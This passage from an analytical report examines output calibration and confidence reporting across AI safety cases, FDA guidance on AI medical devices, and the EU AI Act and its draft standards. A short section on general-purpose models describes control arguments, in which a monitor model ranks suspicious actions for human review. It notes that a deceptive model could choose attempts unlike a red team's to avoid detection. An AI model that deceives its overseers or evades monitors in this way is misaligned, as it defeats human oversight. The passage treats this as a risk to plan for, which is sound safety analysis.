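In practice, calibration deteriorates more in some models than in others. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared several generations of image classifiers in 2021 and found that distribution shift damaged the calibration of the newest ones less than that of older ones. This trend is encouraging, but it can at most suggest which model to choose, because a safety case is about one component and the changes it will meet.

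When only the mix has changed, developers can correct for it by weighting the calibration data. In the speech example, each man counts 1.6 times and each woman 0.4 times, and the recalculated confidence is right again for the new mix. The same weights can correct a conformal cut-off. Weighting loses some precision, so 1,000 cases weighted this way give about as precise a result as 735 unweighted ones. The loss grows as the new mix gets further from the old.

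Weighting assumes that men and women each sound the same as before. That assumption fails in ISO/IEC's other example, where the users speak Austrian German. Some of their words and pronunciations are new, and weighting recordings from Germany cannot show how often the recogniser gets these wrong, so the developers need labelled Austrian recordings.

Another repair is to adjust the system while it runs. In adaptive versions of conformal prediction, the system makes its sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success, with steps sized so that one miss offsets 19 successes. Over a long period, the miss rate settles near 5% even if the data keep changing. However, a 5% rate over a year would allow 18 days in which every set is wrong. The method also requires the true answer soon after each output. A factory can check a sample of its products every day, but a car that misreads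 a sign usually gets no correction.

The ISO/IEC draft requires a slower form of the same check. It requires operators to regularly collect data from actual use and test the network against the thresholds from its original validation, more often where the risk is higher. These thresholds concern performance, but a manufacturer could add one for calibration. SACE also suggests watching for gradual deterioration. In the factory, if the share of products sent to inspectors rose from 10% to 15%, that would be an early sign that something had changed. The share would not rise, however, if the model was also confident about the new products.

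### General-purpose models

Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not for large language models. The rejection argument helps to explain why. In the factory, a dangerous error is a defective product that the model classifies as sound. But a general-purpose model may draft contracts and write software, so there is no single list of right answers to compare its confidence with. Nobody can draw a representative sample of its uses either, because customers have not thought of some of them yet.

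Researchers and developers began to sketch safety cases for such models around 2024. These mostly concern severe harms, such as large cyberattacks, and tend to rely on other kinds of argument. One is the *inability* argument, that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. The evidence for this comes from tests in which skilled people try to get the best possible performance out of the model, not from the model's reported confidence in its answers.

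A *control* argument is that restrictions and monitoring would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from exercises in which a *red team*, people who play the attacker, makes a model attempt harmful actions under the planned safeguards. The model's own stated confidence is worthless as evidence here because the model may be deceiving its overseers. The percentages that Barrett and colleagues calculate for such cases are the assessor's confidence in the argument, not the model's.

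A control argument can still contain a rejection step. A separate monitor, often another model, scores each action for how suspicious it looks, and people review the actions with the highest scores. If they can review 1,000 of 100,000 actions, the safety case depends on how many harmful actions would rank among those 1,000. That depends on the order of the scores, not their calibration. If 300 independent red-team attempts all rank in the top 1,000, the rule of three puts the share of missed attempts below 1%. But this holds only if real attempts resemble the red team's. A model acting to avoid detection would choose attempts that do not, and this deliberate violation of exchangeability is worse than one caused by a change of season.

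The rejection argument becomes usable again when a company gives a general-purpose model a narrow task. If the model sorts incoming insurance claims into ten categories and staff handle the ones it classifies with low confidence, the company can count errors, collect representative cases and test the fallback. The safety case then covers only that task and that version of the model. When the provider releases an update, the new version may assign different confidence scores to the same claims, so the company has to measure again.

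## Medical devices: what regulators ask to see about uncertain outputs

A company that sells a medical device usually has to convince a regulator that its evidence is enough, while a company that sorts insurance claims with a language model can decide that for itself. In the United States, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through *510(k)* notification, in which the manufacturer shows that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

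The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes the evidence that such a submission should contain (FDA, 2025). The agency marked the draft as not for implementation and accepted comments until 7 April 2025. It then put the final version on its "B-list" for fiscal 2026, which, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, holds documents that the agency finishes only if it has the resources. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre, said that staff were still working through the comments and that a final version would come (MedTech Dive, 2026). AI guidance was again among the priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The guidance therefore still appears to be a draft, and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

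### Five requests and their readers

The FDA asks for information about uncertainty in several places, and different people get to read it.

| What the manufacturer should supply | Part of the submission | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of any calibration of the model's output | Software description | FDA reviewers |
| Evidence on the uncertainty of outputs, such as repeatability studies | Performance testing | FDA reviewers |
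| Calibration analysis, for some devices that predict the course of a disease | Performance testing | FDA reviewers |
| Confidence intervals on all performance estimates | Labelling, such as the manual | Clinicians and other users, as well as reviewers |
| The statistical confidence level of predictions, where applicable | Public summary | Anyone |

The first request is the most direct, but it is also easy to satisfy. A manufacturer should include "an explanation of any calibration of the model output", so one that has done no calibration has nothing to explain. The request does not cover how well any calibration worked. The word "calibration" is also ambiguous in this field. Engineers calibrate a blood pressure monitor by adjusting it until its readings match known values, and the FDA uses the word in roughly that sense when it asks which procedures users must repeat to keep a device working.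 The FDA does not define the term in the request about model output, but that request comes directly after one about decision thresholds, which suggests that it means adjustments to scores, such as temperature scaling.

The FDA says that *prognostic* devices, which predict how a patient's condition will develop, "may need" calibration analysis, discrimination analysis or both, among other methods. For devices that express a patient's risk as a continuous score, it lists the calibration plot as one suitable method. The plot compares predicted risk with the share of patients who became ill, but the FDA sets no limit for calibration error. For the same devices, it also lists the ROC curve and *decision curve analysis*, which weighs the benefit of treating patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold against the harm of treating those who did not need it.

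### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

The FDA says it asks about the uncertainty of outputs because reviewers need this information to interpret them. It suggests two kinds of study. A *repeatability* study measures the same patient several times with the same operator and device, while a *reproducibility* study changes the operator or the device. Either study can use the model's probability score, and the usual summaries are the standard deviation and the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

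Suppose a nurse photographs one mole five times with the same phone, and an app returns scores of 62, 70, 66, 58 and 74. The mean is 66, the standard deviation is about 6.3 and the coefficient of variation is just under 10%. If the app recommends a specialist at 60 or above, the photograph that scored 58 leads to different advice from the other four. A clinician would want to know that, but could not tell from a single score of 58.

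A precision study cannot show whether a score of 66 is right because, as the FDA points out, it does not measure the patient's true condition. An app that gave every mole a score of 90 would be perfectly repeatable, however many of the moles were malignant. Repeatability therefore supports a confidence figure but does not replace a calibration test, which the FDA recommends for fewer devices.

### The FDA's own example

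In the public summary, a manufacturer should describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions" and any other measures of confidence and uncertainty, as applicable. This request has the widest audience and is the hardest to interpret. "Confidence level" usually means the 95% in a 95% interval, which would make this a request about performance intervals, but "of predictions" suggests output confidence.

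The FDA's worked example suggests that performance intervals are enough. The draft ends with a complete public summary for an invented device that screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall, using a ten-second electrocardiogram. The description mentions an output on the likelihood of disease, but the clinician receives one of only three messages:

- Disease X is present, and the patient needs further evaluation.
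- Disease X is unlikely, but the clinician should still use judgment.
- The recording failed the quality checks.

The summary gives 95% intervals for the device's accuracy in a study of 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom had the disease. The device detected the disease in 84% of the patients who had it (95% interval: 82.9% to 85%) and correctly ruled it out in 83% of those who did not. The summary contains no score for individual patients and no calibration analysis.

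A clinician can still learn something about an individual patient from these averages. In 1,000 patients like those in the study, 200 have the disease. The device flags 168 of them, along with 136 healthy people, so about 55% of positive results are correct. This percentage, the *positive predictive value*, can serve as a calibrated confidence figure, but because it is the same for every positive result, it cannot distinguish the 168 patients who have the disease from the 136 who don't.

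It also depends on how common the disease is. If a clinic uses the device on people of whom only 5% have Disease X, the share becomes

$$\frac{0.84 \times 0.05}{0.84 \times 0.05 + 0.17 \times 0.95} \approx 21\%$$

The device has not changed, but four out of five positive results are now false alarms. The FDA lists changes in disease prevalence among the things manufacturers could monitor after a device goes on sale, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices.

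The confidence intervals, the requested information that most reliably reaches clinicians, describe only averages. The labelling advice also says that manufacturers should explain what the output means, how to use it, and any additional metrics shown alongside it. The draft does not require them to display a confidence figure with each result. The 510(k) route does not push them to do so either, because they compare their device with an older one. In the example, the FDA's table lists the two devices' outputs as similar because both report whether the disease is present.

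### Results that a device withholds

The third message in the example, the failed quality check, is a form of abstention. The FDA examines abstention more carefully than confidence figures because abstention can inflate a device's test results. A quality check may discard images that are sharp but hard to classify. The device then looks more accurate because the results exclude its hardest cases.

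The FDA describes two phone apps for a skin disease that use the same diagnostic model but differ in how strictly they reject images. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients who have the disease, the effect looks like this:

| | Strict app | Lenient app |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 200 | 20 |
| Disease found among the rest | 760 of 800 | 882 of 980 |
| Detection rate without the rejected images | 95% | 90% |
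| Detection rate if every rejection counts as a miss | 76% | 88% |

The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis under the worst-case assumption in the last row. The same check would suit any device that withholds low-confidence results, since a manufacturer could otherwise improve the measured accuracy by raising the confidence threshold.

The worst case can be too harsh, because the clinic may take another photograph of a rejected patient or send them to a specialist. It is accurate for patients who go home without a result and never return. To judge which row is closer to the truth, the manufacturer needs to know what clinics do after a rejection, as well as the statistics.

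### Two authorised devices

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and no eye specialist has to interpret them. If the images are good enough, the software either reports more than mild diabetic retinopathy and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends rescreening in 12 months. Otherwise, it reports insufficient quality. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87% of those with the condition and gave a negative result for about 90% of those without it.

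The staff cannot tell whether a negative result was clear or only just below the threshold. This design is defensible because the clinic has no eye specialist, which is why it uses the device, and its staff have little expertise to interpret a figure such as 43%. The developer has also chosen the threshold and tested the device at that setting. The design is worse for patients with borderline negative results, who might benefit from returning after six months instead of twelve.

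Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, authorised in 2024, estimates the risk that a hospital patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. It shows the clinician a risk score and one of four risk categories. A graded output makes sense here because the clinician is weighing other evidence about the patient and can respond in several ways, from closer observation to immediate treatment.

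A clinician can read a risk score as a probability, even one that runs from 0 to 100, only if they know how often patients with that score turned out to have sepsis. This is much easier to test when scores are grouped into categories. If a category contains 300 patients in a study and 45 of them have sepsis, the observed rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 19%. If the same study spreads 1,200 patients over a hundred separate scores, each score has about 12 patients, too few to estimate a rate reliably. A manufacturer that shows a finely graded score is therefore offering more precision than a study of ordinary size can verify.

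### Disclosure as a risk control

Whether a device should show a confidence figure depends partly on how the manufacturer intends to control the device's risks. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these risks, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks they create, controls those that are unacceptable and checks that the controls work. The manufacturer must set criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not prescribe the levels. The FDA recommends the version of ISO 14971 that it recognises and a companion document on machine learning, AAMI CR34971. Both are voluntary, but US regulations require manufacturers to analyse and manage risks.

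The FDA wants manufacturers to consider hazards such as users misunderstanding a device's output or lacking the information to interpret it. A confidence figure could help with that. But in its advice on transparency, the FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". It explicitly includes the risk that a device performs worse for some groups of patients.

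Suppose a skin cancer app misses 10% of cancers overall but 30% in patients with dark skin, and the manual discloses this. Among 100 patients with dark skin who have cancer, the app misses 30. A doctor who has read the manual knows that negative results are less reliable for patients with dark skin, but not which ones are wrong. The doctor can refer all these patients to a specialist, which avoids relying on false negatives but makes the app useless for them, or can accept the app's results, in which case the disclosure has changed nothing.

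A confidence figure for each patient could improve on the manual's warning if, within the group, it were lower for the 30 missed cancers than for correct negative results. A figure that only reflected the group's higher error rate would add nothing to that warning. The doctor would also have to understand the figure and act on it.

The FDA lets manufacturers decide whether to use the display as a risk control. Those who do should explain how it addresses the risk, and if they support that claim with usability testing, the tests should show that users can find the information and apply it. The FDA also warns that visualisations meant to explain a model's output can seriously mislead users if badly designed. The draft gives good reasons for testing a displayed confidence figure, but it may also make omitting the figure the easier choice, because a manufacturer that does so avoids having to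 provide this evidence.

### Risk scores that escape review

The draft guidance matters only for software that the FDA reviews, and in January 2026 the agency narrowed that range. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
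2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, without relying mainly on the software.

Until 2026, the FDA held that a risk score failed the third criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the sentence from the 2022 guidance that treated "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease" as a specific diagnostic output. The 2026 version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, omits that sentence. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This does not make the software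 exempt by law, and FDA Law Blog points out that the agency can withdraw its leniency whenever it sees a need.

The FDA's first example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency will not regulate this program, but it continues to regulate the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. At a public briefing, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official explained that the 24-hour version fails the fourth criterion because a clinician with little time cannot review the basis for a prediction and is more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. Similarly, the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements for a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year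 after a lung transplant, but it will enforce them for one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment. The FDA also still classifies sepsis alarms as devices.

Extra time to think does little to help a doctor judge whether a program's risk estimates are calibrated. The doctor can check that the program used the right blood pressure and that its sources are sound, but cannot tell from a single case whether a stated risk of 20% is really 10%. A few cases are not enough either, so checking calibration requires a study of many patients. If 20 patients each have a true risk of 20%, there is still a 21% chance that two or fewer will have an event, and two is the number expected at a true risk of 10%.

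To help clinicians make such a judgment, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling summarise how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including results from clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. In one example, a program for patients with chronic lung disease shows how many days of step counts are missing and how much the daily counts vary. These details give clinicians useful reasons to doubt a particular recommendation, and may be easier to act on than a percentage. But the FDA's list does not include a calibration test.

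The draft guidance suggests calibration analysis specifically for prognostic devices, but some prognostic software now needs no submission, so its makers have nowhere to present that analysis to the FDA. The FDA can reasonably argue that slow decisions leave time for other tests and second opinions. However, software that overstates risk would still push every patient's treatment in the same direction, and no reviewer would have checked for the error beforehand.

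The FDA has not yet settled its approach to generative AI, which produces text or images. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had apparently authorised no generative AI device by June 2026. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed framework as rating a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Output confidence is not one of these two criteria. It would matter most for a device that rates high on both, because such a device needs some way to detect when a person should take over a case.

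### The European device rules

Annex I of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which is binding law, requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. Software must also perform repeatably and reliably. A manufacturer can state the limits of accuracy as intervals for the device's overall performance, so these provisions do not clearly require a confidence figure for each result.

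The regulation is firmer about disclosure than the FDA's draft because it ranks the ways to control a risk. Manufacturers must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. A confidence figure that the clinician merely reads falls in the last category, but it is closer to a protective measure if the device uses it to withhold doubtful results. A manufacturer that could have built a device to do this would therefore have trouble arguing that showing a percentage on the screen was enough. The European edition of ISO 14971 is a harmonised standard under the regulation.

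Medical software can also fall under the EU's AI Act. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the Act and the device rules overlap. As the AI Act then stood, a medical AI system counted as high-risk if it was a device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules required an independent body to assess it. Most diagnostic software requires this assessment. Its manufacturer has to satisfy both laws but can keep a single set of technical documentation. The guidance is not binding, so any duty to report output confidence would have to come from the AI Act itself.

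## The EU AI Act: declared accuracy and interpretable output

The AI Act has no provision on output confidence or calibration. A duty to report either would have to come from its general requirements for high-risk systems, mainly Articles 13, 14 and 15. Most of these requirements apply to the *provider*, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the *deployer*.

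Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists these uses, and the European Commission gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are products covered by the laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products.

The three articles do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

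| Provisions | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 to 15, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 to 15, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 53 and 55, for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The amending regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. Article 15 fits that description, since only its date has changed.

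One amendment does affect human oversight. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. This makes it slightly less certain that staff will understand a confidence figure well enough to use it, although deployers must still assign oversight to competent people.

### Declared accuracy is an average

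Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't define accuracy or set a minimum. Recital 74, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that the level should suit the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and urges providers to avoid misleading statements.

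Suppose a provider sells a tool that sorts job applications into a shortlist and a reject pile. In a test, an experienced panel reads 1,000 applications and judges 100 of the applicants suitable. The tool shortlists 200 people, of whom 85 are suitable, and correctly rejects 785 of the other 800. It agrees with the panel on 870 of the 1,000 applications, so the provider declares an accuracy of 87%.

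| Output | Applicants | Tool agrees with the panel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 of the shortlist | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Rest of the shortlist | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Rejected | 800 | 785 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |

A shortlisted person has a 42.5% chance of being suitable, falling to 30% for those ranked below the top 50, but a recruiter who has read the instructions might assume the chance is 87%. The declared figure is correct, but it does not match the reliability of any of the three kinds of output. A performance interval, here about 85% to 89%, would not help either.

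A provider could also declare a calibration metric, but the wording does not clearly require it. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The duty to declare covers only *accuracy* metrics, so a provider can argue that calibration is one of the other metrics. Even a declared calibration error would be an average over the test, so the recruiter would still see no figure for the applicant on the screen.

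Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires more detail. The provider must describe the metrics and test data, include signed test reports, and explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate for the system. It must also give the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used. But this documentation is for the authorities, and the recruiter normally doesn't see it.

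### What "appropriate" leaves to the provider

The meaning of "appropriate accuracy" has become a research subject of its own, for example for Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*. Critics object to treating accuracy as an objective, purely technical property. In their view, whoever chooses the metric also decides which errors matter most and who bears the risk. The applicant tool illustrates the point if we compare it with a stricter one and with a program that rejects everybody:

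| | Broad tool | Strict tool | Rejects everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shortlisted | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Suitable people found, of 100 | 85 | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 42.5% | 67% | – |
| Balanced accuracy | 86% | 69% | 50% |

The program that rejects everybody has higher plain accuracy than the broad tool but lower *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the success rates for suitable and unsuitable applicants. The strict tool saves the employer many pointless interviews but turns away 60 suitable people, compared with 15 for the broad tool. Because the employer is the customer, a provider has a commercial reason to prefer the metric that favours the strict tool.

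The provider also chooses what counts as a right answer. It could use a panel's judgment, past hiring decisions or later success in the job. If it uses past decisions, a tool that copies an employer's old prejudices will score well. Success in the job is closer to what the employer wants to know, but nobody can observe it for applicants who were never hired.

Reporting accuracy by group does not remove the problem, and neither does calibration. Suppose the tool gives every applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of being suitable, shortlists those with 80%, and is perfectly calibrated in both of two groups:

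| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants given 80% | 100 | 50 |
| Applicants given 20% | 100 | 150 |
| Suitable applicants | 100 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 20 (20%) | 30 (43%) |

The documentation could truthfully state equal accuracy and perfect calibration for both groups, even though suitable people in Group 2 are more than twice as likely to be rejected. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as fair, which the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" does not define.

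The provider of a recruitment tool also assesses its own conformity with the Act, without an outside body. It therefore judges whether the metric it chose is appropriate, though a market surveillance authority can challenge the result later.

### The case for an implied duty

Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, quotes Article 14 in full in a non-binding guide. As appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things:

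- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- correctly interpret the output
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the output, or to override it
- intervene or stop the system

The fourth item gives the best textual support for a duty to report uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to disregard a particular output needs a reason to treat it differently from the others. An average accuracy of 87% does not provide one, because it is the same for every applicant. A recruiter with only that figure can accept all the outputs, reject all of them, or check a random sample. The Act would then grant the power to disregard individual outputs without the information needed to use that power well.

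The provision on automation bias supports the same conclusion. Over-relying on an output means trusting it more than its reliability justifies, and a person cannot judge that without some idea of how reliable it is. To interpret a number correctly, a person also needs to know what it represents. A recruiter who sees "match: 78" could be looking at a probability, a percentile, or a sum of points that the developers weighted by hand.

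Another argument comes from Recital 74, which mentions EU law on weighing and measuring instruments and invites the Commission to work with metrology authorities. For a shop scale, the law limits the error of each weighing, not just the average over a year. If accuracy in AI should be treated the same way, it includes information about individual outputs.

On this reading, Articles 13 and 14 together require the provider to report how uncertain each output is, at least where the system can estimate it. These estimates would also have to be calibrated, since a person cannot correctly interpret "80% certain" if such outputs are right only half the time. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova have made a related argument about general-purpose models.

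### The case against it

The Act spells out specific duties where Parliament and the Council wanted them. Article 15 specifies the information that must go into the instructions for use. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 normally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Parliament and the Council could have required a confidence figure with each output just as explicitly, but did not. Breaches of the requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is a good reason not to infer a detailed technical duty from general wording.

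The general wording is also qualified. The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the people overseeing the system should interpret its output taking into account, "for example", the available tools and methods. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. It could therefore satisfy Article 14 with training, a second reader for borderline cases and a list of situations in which the tool performs badly.

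The Act requires only awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should go further and regulate the risk itself. Under the current wording, a provider can argue that a warning and a training course are enough. A warning might not change anyone's behaviour, but the awareness requirement does not specify a particular result.

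Other information can give a person reason to doubt a particular output. A recruiting tool could flag a CV that it could not read properly, show which qualifications affected the ranking, or mark two candidates as practically tied. Sometimes such a flag is better than a confidence figure. In AESIA's example, a faulty device misreads a patient's blood values, so an insulin system proposes the wrong dose. If the false values are plausible, the system may assign high confidence to that dose, but a simple check of the device could detect the fault.

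The current text better supports the case against. Article 14 seems to require that overseers have some basis for questioning individual outputs, because their power to disregard outputs would otherwise have little practical use. But the article does not require that basis to be a number, let alone a calibrated probability.

A narrower duty is much easier to defend. If a provider chooses to display a percentage that looks like a probability, Article 13 requires it to make the figure interpretable. A system that labels applicants "90% suitable" when only 50% of them are suitable misleads its users, and listing caveats does not fix this. However, a provider can avoid the duty by removing the figure.

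### What the provider of a ranking tool would have to publish

Suppose the provider changes its product so that the recruiter sees a ranking of all 1,000 applicants. It would have to supply the following:

| Document | Relevant content | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Accuracy and its metrics, circumstances that affect it, performance for specific groups where appropriate, help with interpreting the output, oversight measures | The employer |
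| Technical documentation | Test data and reports, reasons for the choice of metrics, an assessment of the measures that help people interpret the output | Authorities |
| Entry in the EU database | Intended purpose, basic operating logic, instructions for use | The public |

The last row comes from the Act as adopted in 2024, which requires providers of recruitment systems to upload their instructions to a public database. This would make the declared accuracy public, but not the test reports. Applicants have a separate right to learn that a high-risk system is used in the decision and, in many cases, to have the employer explain its role. This right does not include a figure for the reliability of their own ranking.

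Under the narrow reading, the instructions could state that the tool's top 100 contains 65 of the 100 suitable applicants, that it performs worse on CVs with career breaks, and that recruiters should read such CVs themselves. The screen would show only the ranks. If the employer invites 20 people, the recruiter could not tell whether the applicants ranked 20th and 21st are far apart or almost tied.

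Under the broad reading, the provider would have to add information to the ranking. It could divide the list into bands and state what share of applicants in each band the panel considered suitable, such as 8 in 10 for the top 50 in the earlier test. Even this simple version requires a lot of data. With 40 suitable applicants out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The provider would need several times as many applications to narrow it much, and would need that many again for each occupation with a different mix of applicants.

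It would also have to settle what the figure predicts. A panel can label a CV, but a rank has no obvious right answer. The provider could estimate the chance that an applicant belongs among the best 20, is better than the next person on the list, or would do well in the job. Each requires a different calibration test. The employer would learn about success in the job only for the few people it hires, who are not a random sample. If it hires 10 people from the top 50 and 9 do well, the other 40 may still have been much less suitable, because the interviewers picked the best.

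Uncertainty reporting can still be useful despite these difficulties, but a duty only to "report confidence" would leave much unspecified, including what the confidence refers to. A provider could comply by reporting a well-calibrated estimate of whether the panel would like a CV, and recruiters might read it as the chance that the candidate will be good at the work.

### How harmonised standards could settle the question

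A harmonised standard could settle the matter in practice. If it required calibrated confidence for ranking tools, most providers would follow it to gain the presumption of conformity. If the standard did not address confidence, a company could follow it and gain the presumption without reporting any uncertainty, provided the standard covered the relevant parts of Articles 13 and 14. An authority could still challenge the company but would have to overcome the presumption.

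The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work, with a revision of the standards to begin right after publication. If the first edition lacks calibration requirements, a later one could therefore add them.

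The standards most relevant to confidence are in the series prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The series originally had two parts. ISS (2025), the Serbian standards body, described Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and gave the title of Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). In March 2026 it registered a third part for transparency and human oversight, according to its 2026 notice of the same name. The committee then separated the subjects further:

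| Part | Subject in late 2025 | Subject in late 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Logging | Public enquiry began in May 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | – | Human oversight | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | – | Accuracy | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |

Since the change, sources have been inconsistent about Part 2. DIN's notice, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but its summary describes a document on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* already lists the part under its new title. Anyone who relies on a reference to "prEN 18229-2" therefore has to check its date.

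DIN's project entry for Part 4, the separate work on accuracy, lists a start date two days after Article 15 would originally have begun to apply to recruitment tools. The scope published on StandICT.eu covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in all sectors, but does not mention calibration or name any metric. CEN's notice for Part 1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), schedules publication a year after the enquiry starts. On the same schedule, Part 4 would have to enter its enquiry by early December 2026 to be published before the rules for Annex III start to apply, and the Commission would still have to cite it.

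Part 3 has progressed further. DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents, which includes the headings "Testing for automation bias" and "Output interpretation support for designated persons". None of the headings mentions confidence, uncertainty or calibration. The clauses on automation bias and output interpretation begin on the same page and end on the next, so they are unlikely to contain detailed rules on confidence displays. The enquiry ended on 7 October, according to DIN's notice for the draft.

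A test for automation bias could still matter more than a rule about displays. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement such as effective oversight. An inspector can quickly check whether a screen shows a percentage, but finding out whether recruiters rely too much on the tool requires giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. If Part 3 requires such a test, a provider might decide whether to include a confidence figure based on whether it improves the result.

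The clearest public text on calibration is in prEN 18281 (2026), a draft standard for evaluating computer vision systems. Clause 6.10, which is in the free sample, defines expected calibration error by the formula introduced earlier, with equal-width bins. It requires anyone who computes the score to follow that formula and state the number of bins.

The number of bins can change the calibration error substantially. In the earlier example of outputs at 71% and 79% confidence whose errors cancel out, the calibration error is zero with ten bins but 0.09 with twenty, because the two groups then fall into separate bins. Yet the draft puts the requirement to state the number of bins in a note, and under the usual drafting rules, notes in standards cannot contain requirements. The committee would have to move the sentence into the main text to make it clearly binding.

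Clause 6.10 describes how to measure calibration, but it does not require testers to do so or set a limit on the error. Clause 7, which assigns methods to individual tasks such as object detection, is in the part of the draft that standards bodies sell. The draft went to public enquiry in March 2026, with publication planned for March 2027, and is not yet a harmonised standard. Even if it were harmonised, it would not apply to a tool that ranks written applications, for which it refers to separate standards on classification, recommendation and language processing.

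AESIA has also published a non-binding guide to accuracy, which uses an employee promotion system as one of its examples. The guide's section called "Uncertainty and Accuracy" is less than a page long. AESIA says the planned European standard will be the basis for evaluation.

### General-purpose models

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems. A large language model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat interface. The model's provider has duties under Article 53, and also under Article 55 if the model poses *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

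None of the relevant texts asks for calibrated output confidence:

| Text | What it asks for | Closest point to calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content | Those companies must get a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations |
| Article 55 | Evaluation and adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Evaluation must reflect the state of the art |
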